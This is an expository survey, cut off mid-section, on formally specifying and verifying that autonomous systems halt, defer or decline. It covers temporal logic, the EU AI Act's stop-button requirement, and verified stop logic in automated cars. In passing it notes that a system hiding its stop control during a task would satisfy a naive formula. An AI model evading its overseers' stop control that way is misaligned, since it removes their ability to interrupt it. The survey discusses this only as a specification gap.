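# Specifying and verifying that autonomous systems halt, defer or decline to act in distributed settings

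## Halting, deferring and declining as properties of a system

An autonomous system is a computer system that makes decisions independently of its operator. It may be purely software, or it may control a machine such as a car, a drone or a factory robot. People usually want such a system to act, but sometimes they want it not to. A machine should stop when an operator presses the stop button. A robot that is unsure whether it may cross a corridor should wait for an answer, and a software agent should refuse a request that its rules forbid.

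A system halts when it stops acting and stays stopped until an authorised restart. It defers when it holds an action until a condition comes true, an answer arrives or a deadline passes. It declines when it refuses a requested action for good, with no duty to return to it. All three are execution properties, meaning statements about what a system does or does not do while it runs. Formal methods provide logics for writing such statements and techniques for checking them. Both tasks are harder in a distributed system, where several components exchange messages and none has complete information about the system. A stop command can arrive late or not at all, and a component that does not act can leave another waiting for it.

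### Why specifications leave inaction out

*Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) defines a specification as a description of what a system should do. Under that definition, the requirements for a warehouse robot list picking, carrying and charging, but not standing still, which is what the robot does when no requirement applies. Most requirements are also informal, and engineers rely on carefully worded prose. Sogokon and colleagues report that formal specification is still uncommon in industry, partly because practitioners find logical notation counter-intuitive. In *Ensuring Liveness Properties of Distributed Systems*, van Glabbeek (2017) writes that descriptions in English have, almost without exception, turned out to be ambiguous, contradictory or incomplete.

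There is also a technical reason. Computer scientists usually model one run of a system as a trace, the sequence of states the system passes through. *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) treats every trace as infinite and, where a program terminates, repeats its final state forever. This convention is convenient, but it makes different outcomes look alike. A robot that has finished its job, obeyed a stop command, refused its only request or crashed ends in a state that never changes. A robot waiting for an answer looks the same for as long as the wait lasts.

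What separates these cases is the events around the stillness. A usable model therefore has to record commands, requests, answers and restarts alongside the machine's own movements. (Process algebra, a family of languages for describing concurrent systems, can also record refusal sets, the actions in which a process will not take part at a given moment.)

### Safety, liveness and the clock

In 1977 Leslie Lamport divided the properties of concurrent programs into two kinds. A safety property means that nothing bad happens, a liveness property that something good eventually happens. Alpern and Schneider made the division exact by treating a property as a set of traces and asking what a finite part of a trace can settle. A set P is a safety property if every trace outside P has a finite beginning that no continuation can put right. Once two trains have collided, no later good behaviour removes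 the collision. P is a liveness property if every finite beginning, whatever it contains, has some continuation that brings the whole trace into P. In symbols, with α for a finite beginning and β for an infinite continuation:

- safety: every trace outside P has a beginning α such that αβ ∉ P for all β
- liveness: for every α there is a β such that αβ ∈ P

They also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property. Any requirement on single traces can therefore be split into what must never happen and what must eventually happen.

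Temporal logic expresses such requirements by adding operators for time to ordinary logic. "Always p" (often written □p) means that p holds now and at every later moment. "Eventually p" (◇p) means that p holds now or at some later moment, and "within d p" that it does so no more than d time units from now. With → for "if … then", the usual pattern for a reaction is the response property:

`always (command → eventually halted)`

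Adding a deadline gives a bounded response:

`always (command → within d halted)`

The pattern description *Bounded Response* illustrates the timed form with a machine that must inform its user of a suspected malfunction within 11 time units.

The two formulas look alike, but unbounded response is a liveness property and bounded response is a safety property. If an operator gives the command and the machine is still running a million steps later, unbounded response has not been violated, because the machine may yet halt at the next step. Any finite record in which the machine has not halted can be extended to one in which it does, so no log file can prove a violation. Bounded response is violated as soon as d time units pass after the command without a halt, and nothing that happens later can reverse the violation.

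The argument assumes that the clock reaches d. *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* (Henzinger, 1992) traced the safety-like character of bounded response to the progress of time, and defined safety and liveness relative to a condition such as this one. A model that counts one time unit per state meets the condition automatically. In a model with continuous time, the modeller has to impose it, or a trace could contain infinitely many events before the deadline. A stop requirement should include a numerical deadline.

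A system that does nothing satisfies any specification made up only of prohibitions on action. A robot that never leaves its charging dock enters no forbidden zone, breaks no speed limit and does nothing without permission. It also meets the requirement to stop on command, because it has already halted. Alpern and Schneider point out that a safety property cannot require that something eventually happens (a deadline can force action, but only because time keeps advancing). The specification therefore also needs to require work, for instance that the system eventually carries out every permitted request, except while a stop command is in force.

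### One sentence of law, four formulas

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk AI systems, states a stop requirement in ordinary legal prose. In the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, paragraph 4(e) requires that the people who oversee such a system be able, "as appropriate and proportionate", to intervene in its operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that allows it "to come to a halt in a safe state".

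A lawyer can work with that sentence, but an engineer cannot yet test a system against it, because it sets no time limit, does not define a safe state, and does not say what should follow the halt. Let `command` be true when an authorised person gives the stop command, `restart` when an authorised person restarts the system, and `H` when the system has halted in a safe state. Deciding what counts as `H` is an engineering task. A software tool may be safe once its process has ended, but a car is not safe with a dead engine in the middle lane of a motorway. Even once `H` is defined, at least four formulas could plausibly express what the sentence means.

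**Prompt stop.** `always (command → within d H)`

Most engineers would write down and test the requirement that every stop command leads to a safe halt within d. That requirement permits a machine that halts for one second and then restarts by itself. A system that hides the stop control while a task is running also satisfies it trivially, because no one can give a command during the task.

**Lasting stop.** `always (command → within d (H and (H unless restart)))`

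Here "p unless q" means that p holds up to the moment q occurs, and forever if q never occurs. Sogokon and colleagues cite a European railway requirement of similar form: after a train trip, nothing may revoke the emergency brake command until the train has reached standstill and the driver has acknowledged the trip. In standard temporal logic, the more familiar "p until q" also requires that q eventually occurs, so it combines safety and liveness. With "until", a machine that nobody ever restarted would violate the formula.

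**Reachable stop.** `on all paths always (on some path eventually H)`

The prompt and lasting versions constrain each trace separately, so neither covers whether the system could have stopped at moments when nobody gave the command. Expressing that requires branching time, in which each moment has many possible futures and a formula can refer to all of them or to at least one. The formula above, AG EF H in branching-time notation, means that wherever the system has got to, some future still contains a safe halt. Sogokon and colleagues note that linear temporal logic, which deals with single traces, cannot express a requirement of this form. Halpern's *A Note on Knowledge-Based Programs and Specifications* takes a closely related property, weak termination, from Koo and Toueg. It holds when, at every point, there is a possible future in which every process terminates.

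The reachable stop is too weak as a reading of Article 14 because its formula does not mention a person. An agent that ignores its operator but halts whenever its list of jobs runs out satisfies the formula.

**Enforceable stop.** `on all paths always (⟨⟨person⟩⟩ eventually H)`

The double brackets mean that the person has a strategy, a rule for choosing actions, that brings about `H` whatever the system and its surroundings do. The notation comes from *Alternating-time temporal logic*, by Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, which introduced operators that range over the possible outcomes of a game. A formula can then state, for example, that a system has a strategy for reaching a certain state against its environment. For Article 14, the person is the player who needs the strategy, and the AI system is among the opponents.

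The enforceable stop best fits the Article's wording, which requires that people "are enabled" to interrupt the system, because a strategy is the formal counterpart of an ability. If the person can give the command at every moment and the lasting stop holds, then pressing the button is a strategy that works. An engineer can therefore establish the enforceable stop by checking these two simpler properties, which also guarantee the deadline d.

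An ability is of little use to someone who doesn't know how to use it. If a panel has two unlabelled buttons and only one stops the machine, a successful strategy exists, but the operator cannot tell which button to press. Logicians therefore distinguish an objective reading of ability, which requires only that some strategy succeed from the actual state, from a subjective reading, which requires the same strategy to succeed from every state the operator cannot distinguish from the actual one.

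Checking abilities under partial information takes a lot of computation, and no algorithm can decide every case when players have imperfect information and remember everything they have observed. *Towards the Verification of Strategic Properties in Multi-Agent Systems with Imperfect Information* (Ferrando and Malvone, 2021) breaks the model into sub-models for which the question is decidable and builds an approximate answer from them. *Model Checking Strategic Abilities in Information-sharing Systems* (2022) lists ways to restore decidability, including considering only strategies that need no memory, as the tool MCMAS does, and restricting who may observe what. A stop button is an easier case because pressing it takes no memory, though knowing when to press it may take a lot. Article 14 separately requires that overseers can monitor the system and detect anomalies.

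None of this binds anyone yet. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also called the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act. It changed when the duty in Article 14 applies and to whom, but left the article's wording alone. The numbered list of amendments in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an online copy of the official text, skips from Article 11 to Article 17.

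- For high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, it applies from 2 December 2027. For AI in products under the laws listed in Annex I, it applies from 2 August 2028. The general starting date had been 2 August 2026.
- A system already on the market before the relevant date comes under the duty only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.
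- Machinery has moved out of the direct reach of Article 14. The Commission must instead write corresponding requirements into the annex of the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028.
- For products that remain in Section A of Annex I, the Commission may limit Articles 9 to 15, Article 14 included, where product law already gives equivalent or higher protection.

The regulation gives the late arrival of technical standards as one reason for the postponement. Those standards would be the natural place to set a value for d and define a safe state, but they would still leave some room for judgement. Article 14 requires providers to build oversight measures into the system only "when technically feasible" and allows them to leave other measures to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system. No temporal operator corresponds to "appropriate and proportionate", so someone has to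 decide what is proportionate for a given system before there is a formula to check.

### What remains owed after a refusal

Deferring and declining begin with a request. Let `action` be the action sought in that request, so that a new request starts a new obligation. Let `reopened` mark the moment when the system returns to the request because the awaited condition has come true, the answer has arrived or the deadline D has passed.

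Defer: `always (request → ((no action unless reopened) and within D reopened))`

Decline: `always (request → always no action)`

For a request that never reopens, "no action unless reopened" is equivalent to "always no action". Both formulas therefore restrict action in the same way, and the only difference is that a deferring system must return to the request within D. Until D has passed, an observer who records only actions cannot tell whether the system is deferring or declining.

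Without `within D reopened`, a system that silently refuses everything counts as deferring. Real rules can have this gap. Sogokon and colleagues describe work by Webster and others, who formalised a few of the British Rules of the Air for an unmanned aircraft. One rule forbids an aircraft to taxi on the apron or manoeuvring area without permission. It sets no deadline, so an aircraft whose request for permission was lost could wait forever and still comply. Similarly, a specification for declining must also require a notice to the requester within a stated time, or the requester cannot distinguish a refusal from a crash.

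Systems often defer because they are unsure, which can be defined exactly. Halpern models a distributed system as a group of agents, each with a local state that contains all the information it has. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds at every point, in every possible run, where the agent has that same local state. If K means "the agent knows that", the rule that an agent must not act unless it knows the action is permitted can be written as `always (action → K permitted)`.

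Under this definition, two systems can run the same program and give the agent the same initial observations, yet behave differently because their sets of possible runs differ. One of Halpern's examples is a program that adds 1 to y whenever the agent knows that x is 0. Suppose the agent can observe y but not x. If x might have started at any value, the agent never knows that x is 0, and y never changes. If 0 is the only possible starting value, the agent knows that x is 0 without observing it, and y increases at every step.

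We therefore cannot tell from a log of one run whether an agent was right to wait. Halpern makes the same point about a database that must answer "yes" if it knows a statement to be true, "no" if it knows it to be false and "I don't know" otherwise. That requirement is a hyperproperty, a condition on the whole set of runs.

### What distribution changes

van Glabbeek's description of a distributed system is a plain one: multiple components that interact through message passing or some other form of synchronisation. Each component can act only on its local state. Everything else, the network included, belongs to the environment, and the engineer has to state assumptions about how the environment behaves. Halpern gives two typical ones, that messages may be lost and that all messages arrive within five rounds.

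The choice between these assumptions about message delivery determines what a stop button can guarantee. If every message arrives within five rounds, d can be five rounds plus the time the machine takes to stop. If the link may lose every message, a machine that reacts only to commands it receives cannot guarantee any d. It would have to halt when messages stop arriving, so it would also halt whenever the network failed, even if nobody wanted it to.

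Engineers often make an intermediate assumption called fairness, which says roughly that if a system keeps trying something, it eventually succeeds. Under fairness, a lossy link eventually delivers, which is enough for "eventually halted" but gives no deadline. Fairness can also lead to false conclusions, as van Glabbeek shows with two small programs. The first runs two independent processes side by side, one that sets x to 1 and one that increments y forever. The second is a single loop that chooses at each turn between setting x to 1 and incrementing y. Suppose that setting x to 1 represents carrying out the stop command. The independent process will carry it out as long as it makes any progress at all. The loop may choose ordinary work at every turn and never stop, even though a fairness assumption would imply that it eventually does.

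Under a fairness assumption, both programs stop, which is wrong for the loop. Without that assumption, standard theories cannot show that either program stops, because nearly all of them treat the two as equivalent. Van Glabbeek proposes a weaker assumption, justness, under which independent processes make progress but a loop may never make a particular choice. The problem also affects real protocols. When he and his colleagues studied AODV, a widely used routing protocol for wireless networks, they could use established methods to prove that it never creates routing loops, a safety property, but standard techniques were inadequate for packet delivery, a liveness property.

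### Model checking, theorem proving and runtime monitoring

In model checking, an engineer describes a system as states and the transitions between them, and a program automatically explores every state the model can reach. For a safety property, the program searches for a path to a violation. For a liveness property, it searches for a cycle that the system could repeat forever without the required event. It returns any such path or cycle as a counterexample that an engineer can read step by step. SPIN, UPPAAL and PRISM are established model checkers. Webster's group used a model checker to compare a model of an unmanned aircraft's control system with the rules they had formalised. Sogokon and colleagues stress how much such a result depends on whether the formulas capture the rules and the model represents the real aircraft. System size also limits model checking. Ten components with ten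 states each can have ten billion combined states, and a result for ten components does not automatically carry over to eleven.

Theorem proving replaces the search with a mathematical proof that a computer checks. Alpern and Schneider pair each class of property with its own form of argument. Proofs of safety use an invariant, a condition that is true at the start, remains true after every step and rules out the bad event. Proofs of liveness use a quantity that cannot fall forever, such as the speed of a braking vehicle in whole units, and show that it falls at each step until the system reaches its goal. Such proofs can cover any number of components, and some provers also handle continuous motion. Sogokon and colleagues mention a proof of safe separation between road vehicles in the prover KeYmaera and a formalisation of German overtaking rules in another prover, Isabelle. Theorem proving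 requires expert labour because someone has to find the invariant, and a failed attempt may mean only that nobody has found it yet.

A runtime monitor is a program that observes the real system as it runs and checks whether a property has held so far. If it also blocks or replaces actions, it performs enforcement. Monitoring doesn't need a complete model of the system, so it suits components that nobody can model well, but it covers only the run in progress. *Quantitative safety and liveness* (Henzinger, Mazzocchi and Sarac, 2023) describes the safety-liveness classification in terms of whether a finite prefix of a trace can falsify a property, and a monitor only ever has a finite prefix. It can therefore report a breach of the prompt stop as soon as the deadline passes, but can never report a breach of the version without a deadline. It also cannot judge a reachable or enforceable stop,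 because those depend on runs that did not take place. In a distributed system, the monitor's location also affects what it can record. A monitor on the machine records the halt but has no trace of a command that the network lost. A monitor at the operator's console records the command, but its evidence of the halt is a message that may be late. Measuring d between the two places requires synchronized clocks.

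## Automated vehicles that must reach a safe stop

A self-driving car with no human ready to take over needs a way to end the trip when it can no longer drive. A sensor may fail, fog may close in, or the route may leave the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds and conditions for which the manufacturer designed the system. The car should then reach a state called a minimal risk condition, a term from SAE J3016, the industry standard that sorts driving automation into levels. It gets there by a minimal risk manoeuvre, which a car at level 4 or above has to complete without human help.

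*Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) describes the minimal risk condition as the state with the least risk in the current situation, though that risk may still be high. *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) notes that simply stopping could be dangerous in a tunnel or in the left lane of a motorway. An automated car therefore needs at least a reduced ability to drive after a critical error.

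In the formulas for Article 14, `H` stood for a halt in a safe state. For a car it helps to split `H` into two predicates, `stopped` and `safe`. `stopped` depends only on the car, and a wheel-speed sensor can settle it. `safe` also depends on the lane, the traffic and whether an ambulance needs to get past, so it can change from true to false while the car stands still. Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles*, make this dependence explicit by giving each mode m, such as "clear view" or "blocked view", its own set of safe states:

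`for every mode m: always (mode = m → state in Safe(m))`

The same position and speed can then be acceptable with a clear view and unacceptable when a parked van might be hiding a pedestrian.

### A car with three ways to stop

*A Formally Verified Fail-Operational Safety Concept for Automated Driving* (Fu, Groote and colleagues, 2020) presents a control system designed to bring a car to a safe state even after two faults, and in some cases three. It has three channels of decreasing ability. The nominal channel does the ordinary driving, using the full set of sensors and processors and a primary network. The safety channel has its own controller, a few sensors of its own, simpler algorithms and a secondary network, which is enough to pull over. The emergency channel uses no sensors and can only brake. Fu and colleagues expect this design to cost less than the three complete copies and a voter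 used in aircraft such as the Boeing 777, but they give no cost figures.

Monitors in each part of the system look for faults. The main controller and the safety controller also test each other by sending a challenge and checking the response. The results of these checks determine the car's mode.

| Mode | What leads to it | What the car does |
|---|---|---|
| Nominal | No fault | The nominal channel drives, with the safety channel on standby |
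| Detour | A fault in the safety channel | The nominal channel drives to the nearest repair shop |
| Comfort stop | A fault in the nominal channel, or the car leaves its operational design domain | The safety controller pulls over gently |
| Safe stop | A fault in the main controller's monitor or the primary network | The safety controller pulls over quickly, or stops in the lane if necessary |
| Emergency stop | A further fault during a detour, or loss of the safety controller during a comfort stop | The main controller brakes as hard as it can, without steering around anything |

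Fu and colleagues give an example with three faults. A sensor fails, and the monitor that detected the failure fails before reporting it. The main controller detects the monitor's failure, shuts down the driving software that ran alongside the monitor and informs the safety controller, which begins a comfort stop. The safety controller then stops responding before the car has come to rest. The main controller detects the missing responses and brakes.

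The safety controller cuts power to the main controller before starting to pull the vehicle over, because a faulty main controller might send any command to the brakes and steering.

Fu and colleagues wrote five requirements for this design:

1. The system never deadlocks.
2. Exactly one non-faulty component controls the car at any time.
3. Nominal mode always degrades to detour, comfort stop or safe stop when necessary.
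4. Detour degrades to emergency stop when necessary.
5. Comfort stop degrades to safe stop or emergency stop when necessary.

The system model consists of 746 lines of mCRL2, a language and toolset for describing and checking concurrent processes, and the requirements take up 71 lines of formulas. No component has more than ten states, but together the components have 10 billion transitions and over a billion states in the final configuration. An earlier passage of the paper gives a much smaller figure of 2 million states. The check took several days on a powerful server, and the final model met all five requirements.

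After more than ten days of computation, the tool found a deadlock in an earlier version of the design. It appeared only when the network could hold three messages at once, and the design had passed every check with room for one or two. The safety controller had filled the primary network with reports of a faulty sensor and then failed. The main controller detected the failure and tried to send the command for a detour, but the network was full, and the main controller could not receive the waiting reports until it had sent its command. Fu and colleagues fixed this by letting it receive reports while its command waited. Road tests would probably not have produced this sequence of events. Because the deadlock did not appear at smaller capacities, the final design's pass with room for three messages does not guarantee that it would pass with room for four.

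### What the emergency-stop formula guarantees

The formulas are in the modal mu-calculus, a logic for systems whose steps carry the names of actions. `[a]p` means that every step a leads to a state where p holds, `<a>p` that some step a does. `true*` stands for any finite sequence of actions. The requirement that the system never deadlocks is short:

`[true*]<true>true`

Whatever has happened so far, at least one more action is possible. Requirement 4 is longer, but it becomes readable once the message parameters are gone:

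`[true* . detour][true*][fault][(not stop)*]<true* . stop>true`

The formula covers every run in which the car receives the command for a detour and a relevant fault later occurs. It requires that after the fault, as long as the system has not issued an emergency stop, some continuation still leads to one.

This is the reachable stop of the previous section, limited to the period between the fault and the stop, and it has the same weakness. If the network can deliver either the stop command or another diagnostic message at each step after the fault, the formula holds, because the stop is always one step away. But the model also has a run in which the network delivers diagnostic messages forever and the car never stops.

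A fairness assumption closes the gap. Suppose that whenever a run passes through a state infinitely often, it also takes each of the steps available there infinitely often. The model has finitely many states, so an infinite run without a stop must visit some state again and again. By the formula, a path leads from that state to a stop. By fairness, the run takes the path's opening step infinitely often, so it visits the next state on the path infinitely often too, and the same reasoning carries it along until the stop occurs. This contradicts the assumption that the run contained no stop. (A run cannot avoid the stop by getting stuck either, because from a stuck state no stop is reachable and the formula would fail.)

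Whether that assumption holds for a real car depends on its network. In the model, messages leave the buffer in random order, so chance alone could delay the stop command forever, and the fairness assumption rules this out. A real network with strict priorities might delay a low-priority message for as long as more urgent messages keep arriving, much as van Glabbeek's looping program may choose ordinary work at every turn. The engineer would have to show that the stop command gets priority.

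The mu-calculus can also express a stop that needs no fairness:

`μX.(<true>true and [not stop]X)`

The symbol μ marks a least fixed point. Here it means that every action other than a stop leads to a state where the same condition holds, and that this can go on for only finitely many steps, so every run must reach a stop. A single endless exchange of diagnostic messages would violate the formula, even if no real network would produce it. Assumptions that rule out such runs can be written into the formula, but Spronck, Luttik and Willemse (2024) note that doing this by hand is error-prone. Their paper, *Progress, Justness and Fairness in Modal μ-Calculus Formulae*, supplies templates, with proofs of correctness, for liveness properties under progress, justness, weak fairness, strong fairness and hyperfairness. An engineer can then choose the weakest assumption that the network meets.

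None of these versions contains a deadline. Fu and colleagues' model has no clock, and every mode change in it is instantaneous and certain to succeed.

Its more important assumptions are that monitors detect every fault, every fault is permanent, and the power supply and the secondary network never fail. The model also allows only combinations of faults that leave some degraded mode available, so the modelled car never runs out of ways to stop. In the formula, `stop` is the moment when a braking command leaves the network, and Fu and colleagues assume that the car is in a safe state as soon as it enters safe stop or emergency stop. The model does not include the road, so its result covers only the logic that hands control from one channel to another, for which it is strong evidence.

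### Telling a safe stop from an emergency stop

*Design and Formal Verification of a Safe Stop Supervisor* (Krook, Svensson and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes a planned safe stop from emergency braking. The test car, an experimental electric vehicle at the KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm, had to drive from one parking lot to another. A program called the supervisor decides which planner controls the car. If satellite positioning fails or a path planner finds no route, the supervisor activates a safe stop planner. This planner discards any trajectories in a library of precomputed stops that would hit something, and chooses among the rest by where and when they end. If it finds no suitable trajectory, the supervisor orders emergency braking. Krook and colleagues accept that emergency braking does not, in general, put the car in a minimal risk condition, but they use it because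 they consider a car with critical failures safer standing than moving.

They wrote the requirements in linear temporal logic and checked them with SPIN. Two of them concern stopping for good:

- `always (sensor failure → eventually (safe stop or emergency stop))`
- `(always eventually goal) or (eventually always safe stop) or (eventually always emergency stop)`

Both demand that a stop actually occurs, in every run of the model, where Fu and colleagues' formula demands only that it stay reachable. "Eventually always" also makes the stop a lasting one, because only a repair and a reboot can end it. Further formulas are meant to allow a safe stop only after an error and a success of the stop planner, and emergency braking only if that planner has failed. (As printed, these formulas lack a pair of brackets. On the usual reading, where "and" binds more tightly than "or", they tie the stop to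 the planner's result after only one of the four kinds of error. The published code may differ.)

SPIN verified all seven requirements in about four minutes. Krook and colleagues also used it to check the claim that the car never reaches its goal, which they hoped was false. SPIN found a counterexample in 0.6 seconds, so the modelled car can finish its trip and does not pass the other checks merely by standing still. They then made the positioning signal fail in simulation and on the real vehicle, and the car stopped beside the road each time.

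The supervisor is proved correct only on the assumption that everything around it works. The model assumes that emergency braking can always stop the car, and Krook and colleagues leave the detection of hazardous conditions to future research. They also translated the supervisor into SPIN's input language by hand. In a follow-up paper, *Formal Synthesis of Safe Stop Tactical Planners for an Automated Vehicle*, Krook, Kianfar and Fabian (2020) point out that any proof no longer applies once someone changes the software without updating the model to match. They tried two tools that generate a planner directly from its requirements, Supremica and TuLiP, and found that these removed some of the drawbacks but introduced others.

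This work treats `safe stop` and `emergency stop` as separate predicates, but `safe stop` becomes true when the stop planner succeeds. Whether the chosen spot is a good one depends on how the planner weighs locations, which the SPIN verification did not cover.

### Proving that the car stops in time

Systems that mix continuous motion with discrete decisions are called hybrid systems. Distance and speed change continuously, so a search through a finite set of states can only approximate them. *Formal Development of Safe Automated Driving using Differential Dynamic Logic* (Selvaraj, Ahrendt and Fabian, 2022) uses a logic in which programs can contain differential equations, and KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for that logic.

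The car has a nominal controller, which may be any algorithm, including a learned one, and a safety controller that either passes on the nominal controller's requested acceleration or replaces it with full braking. The car must not exceed a critical speed at or beyond a critical position. If the critical speed is zero, the car must not cross that position.

The safety controller decides at intervals of at most T seconds. Before passing on a request, it works out how far the car would travel if it accelerated as hard as the nominal controller can until the next decision and then braked fully:

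`D = vT + aT²/2 + (v + aT)²/(2b)`

Here v is the current speed, a is the nominal controller's maximum acceleration and b is the car's deceleration under full braking. If the distance to the line is at least D, the car carries out the request. Otherwise it brakes. At 20 metres per second (72 km/h), with a = 2 m/s², b = 5 m/s² and T = 0.1 s, D is about 42.8 metres, compared with the 40 metres the car needs to stop if it brakes at once.

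The proof uses the invariant that the distance to the line is never less than the current braking distance, v²/(2b). This holds at the start by assumption, and each decision preserves it. At the line the distance is zero, so v must also be zero. Because v, a, b and T are symbols, one proof covers every car that fits the model.

Selvaraj and colleagues proved five variants, and one of them exposed an error that testing could easily have missed. This variant used the requested acceleration instead of the greatest possible one, so that the safety controller would intervene less often. If the request is for gentle braking, the car may stop before the interval T has passed, but the formula then treats it as rolling backwards and gives too short a distance. For a car travelling at 2 metres per second, with a request to brake at 3 metres per second squared and an interval of one second, the formula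 gives 0.6 metres, but the car needs 0.67 to stop. If the line were 0.63 metres ahead, the controller would approve the request and the car would cross it. Selvaraj and colleagues fixed the error by splitting the formula into two cases. They also showed that KeYmaera X would have accepted the faulty version if the model had included the car's state only at the end of each full interval.

The proofs cover motion along a single lane. They assume that the car follows each acceleration command exactly, without delay or disturbance, and never rolls backwards. They also exclude every run in which the line appears closer than the braking distance, for example because someone steps out from behind a van. Such cases do happen, although no controller could stop in time. Another module chooses where the line is, and the proofs would still hold if that module put the line in the middle of a junction.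 The requirement is a safety property, so a car that halts a kilometre early also satisfies it.

*Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) proves that a car will cross several lanes and stop at a target position on the shoulder without hitting anyone, assuming that all other vehicles keep a constant speed. A second proof covers a car that can switch to a simpler collision-avoidance controller. Under a different assumption about the surroundings, it rules out collisions but does not guarantee where the car stops.

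### Stops that did harm

Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *When Stopping Fails*, gathered publicly documented incidents and sorted them by which part of the driving software seemed to fail: perception, planning or control. Their table has eleven entries, most with two labels. Control appears in seven, planning in six and perception in five.

Seven entries describe vehicles that obstructed others. In Austin, Texas, in 2026, a driverless car reportedly stopped in the roadway near a shooting that killed three people and put fourteen in hospital. It blocked an ambulance until first responders steered it away by hand. In 2024, also in Austin, several automated cars pulled over in a severe storm, as their safety response required, and partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp. San Francisco's transport agency reported in 2023 that robotaxis had repeatedly made unplanned stops in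 travel lanes and held up buses and trams. One of the seven vehicles was a food delivery robot that got in the way of a fire engine.

The other four entries include a vehicle that drove away from police officers during a stop and another that dragged a pedestrian whom a human driver had hit. More readiness to stop might have helped in these cases, so the collection does not only show that automated cars stop too much.

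This evidence is thin. Five of the eleven entries come from a single California hearing, and most of the rest come from news reports. Nobody counted the uneventful stops, so the table gives no rate. Tandon and colleagues also inferred the labels from public accounts, and a car that a bystander sees "stall" may have lost power, lost its connection or carried out its manoeuvre exactly as designed. The table does show that a stationary car can do harm, and in the Austin storm the cars stopped on purpose.

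### The proof or the definition

Suppose the car that blocked the ambulance in Austin had been running any of these verified systems. Fu and colleagues' formula would hold because a braking command could still reach the brakes. Krook and colleagues' would hold because an emergency stop counts as an acceptable end. The car would have met Selvaraj and colleagues' requirement by being at rest before the line. No model checker or theorem prover would have reported a violation, because none of the formulas includes a term for the ambulance. In cases like this, the fault lies in the definition of the safe state, and checking the same formulas for longer or more carefully would not find it.

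The obvious repair is to add a predicate `blocking` and require that a stopped car never blocks anyone:

`always (stopped → not blocking)`

A car that has lost drive power cannot guarantee that the place where it stops will remain safe. It may stop in an empty street and block an ambulance ten minutes later. According to Zheng and colleagues, a guarantee requires the car to stay within a set of states from each of which some available control keeps it in the set. A car that cannot move can only stay put, so its set can contain only places that will remain safe whatever happens next, and many city streets have none.

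A requirement that such a car could meet would ask for a response:

`always ((stopped and blocking) → within d (not blocking or help requested))`

Model checking could establish that the supervisor reacts whenever `blocking` is true. The perception system would have to make `blocking` true at the right moments by recognising a siren, a police officer's gesture or a shouted instruction. Tandon and colleagues want cars to have these abilities and to accept remote guidance, but they present them as directions for research. The verified systems' assumptions are partly to blame, because a proof that assumes every relevant condition is detected will not hold on a road where the car fails to notice the officer.

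As an alternative, Kröger and Brettin suggest restricting where the car may drive. If the only possible stop on some stretch of road would carry an unacceptable risk, the car should not use that stretch, even if it can drive there well. Then a stop that is acceptable, and not merely the least bad, stays reachable throughout the trip. The car would have fewer roads available, with narrow streets and roads without a shoulder the most likely to be excluded. Kröger and Brettin also cite work by Gyllenhammar and others in which whether a stop is acceptable depends on how often such manoeuvres happen, how risky the position is and how readily someone resolves it. On that view, no yes-or-no predicate can capture `safe`, and an engineer would need probabilities.

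### Leaving the stopped state

The lasting stop in the previous section ended with an authorised restart, which the proofs in this section barely cover. Krook and colleagues' stop states end only with repair and a reboot. In Fu and colleagues' design, every fault is permanent, so the car can degrade but never recover.

Regulation does address the restart, briefly. As Kröger and Brettin report, the European rules let a fully automated vehicle leave its minimal risk condition only after confirmation that the cause has gone. That confirmation can come from the car's own checks, from an operator on board or at a distance, or from both. The standard ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction. In the notation of the previous section, both contain a condition about knowledge:

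`always (restart → K cause gone)`

K refers to whoever confirms, and the confirmation is only as reliable as that party's information. A remote operator depends mainly on the stranded car's own sensors, one of which may be the reason it stopped. Kröger and Brettin list nearly 30 reasons for stopping, including a lost radio link, which leaves the operator unable to see or command the car. Others include flash ice, failed power supplies, unruly passengers and combinations of events that no designer imagined. The right way to restart differs from one reason to the next.

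Restarting may be unsafe even when the cause of the stop has certainly gone. A car that stopped on a motorway shoulder for heavy rain has to merge from standstill into fast traffic once the rain ends, and Kröger and Brettin think an operator may reasonably decide to leave it where it is. A harder case is a faulty car stopped in a live lane. It may be safest to move it slowly to the shoulder, but the fault is still present, so the European condition, taken literally, forbids the move. The rules contain no procedure for a car whose fault cannot be cleared. Moving the car is also risky because the connection may drop halfway, the car may swerve into the next lane, or it may surprise drivers who expected it to stay put.

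Kröger and Brettin worked through five of the reasons for stopping as trees of yes-or-no questions, in two sessions with at most eight participants. The exercise shows how quickly the cases multiply, but not how often each occurs. In some cases the operator must either leave the car in an unacceptable position or move it at an unacceptable risk. National rules differ on who may act. Under German law, the remote operator reviews manoeuvres that the car proposes. In Switzerland, if the automated system cannot move the car, only a driver who is physically present may move it. The ambulance then has to wait until that driver arrives or, as in Austin, until someone on the scene takes the wheel.

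## Stopping a group of machines over an unreliable network

Two warehouse robots are carrying a steel beam, one at each end, when a supervisor orders them by radio to stop. If one robot stops and the other drives on, the beam falls. An engineer can verify, as with the cars, that each robot obeys every stop command it receives. But the radio link may deliver a command late or to only one robot, and verifying each robot separately does not cover these failures.

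### Stopping at the same moment

The robots face a version of the coordinated attack problem, a puzzle from the 1970s. Two generals are camped on separate hills above an enemy. They win if they attack together, but a general who attacks alone loses. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, show that generals who insist on a guarantee of attacking together never attack, even if every message gets through.

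Suppose general A sends general B a proposal to attack at dawn, and the message arrives. A will not attack without knowing that it arrived, so B sends an acknowledgement. Now B does not know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and B knows that A will not attack without it. A can acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A does not know whether that message arrived.

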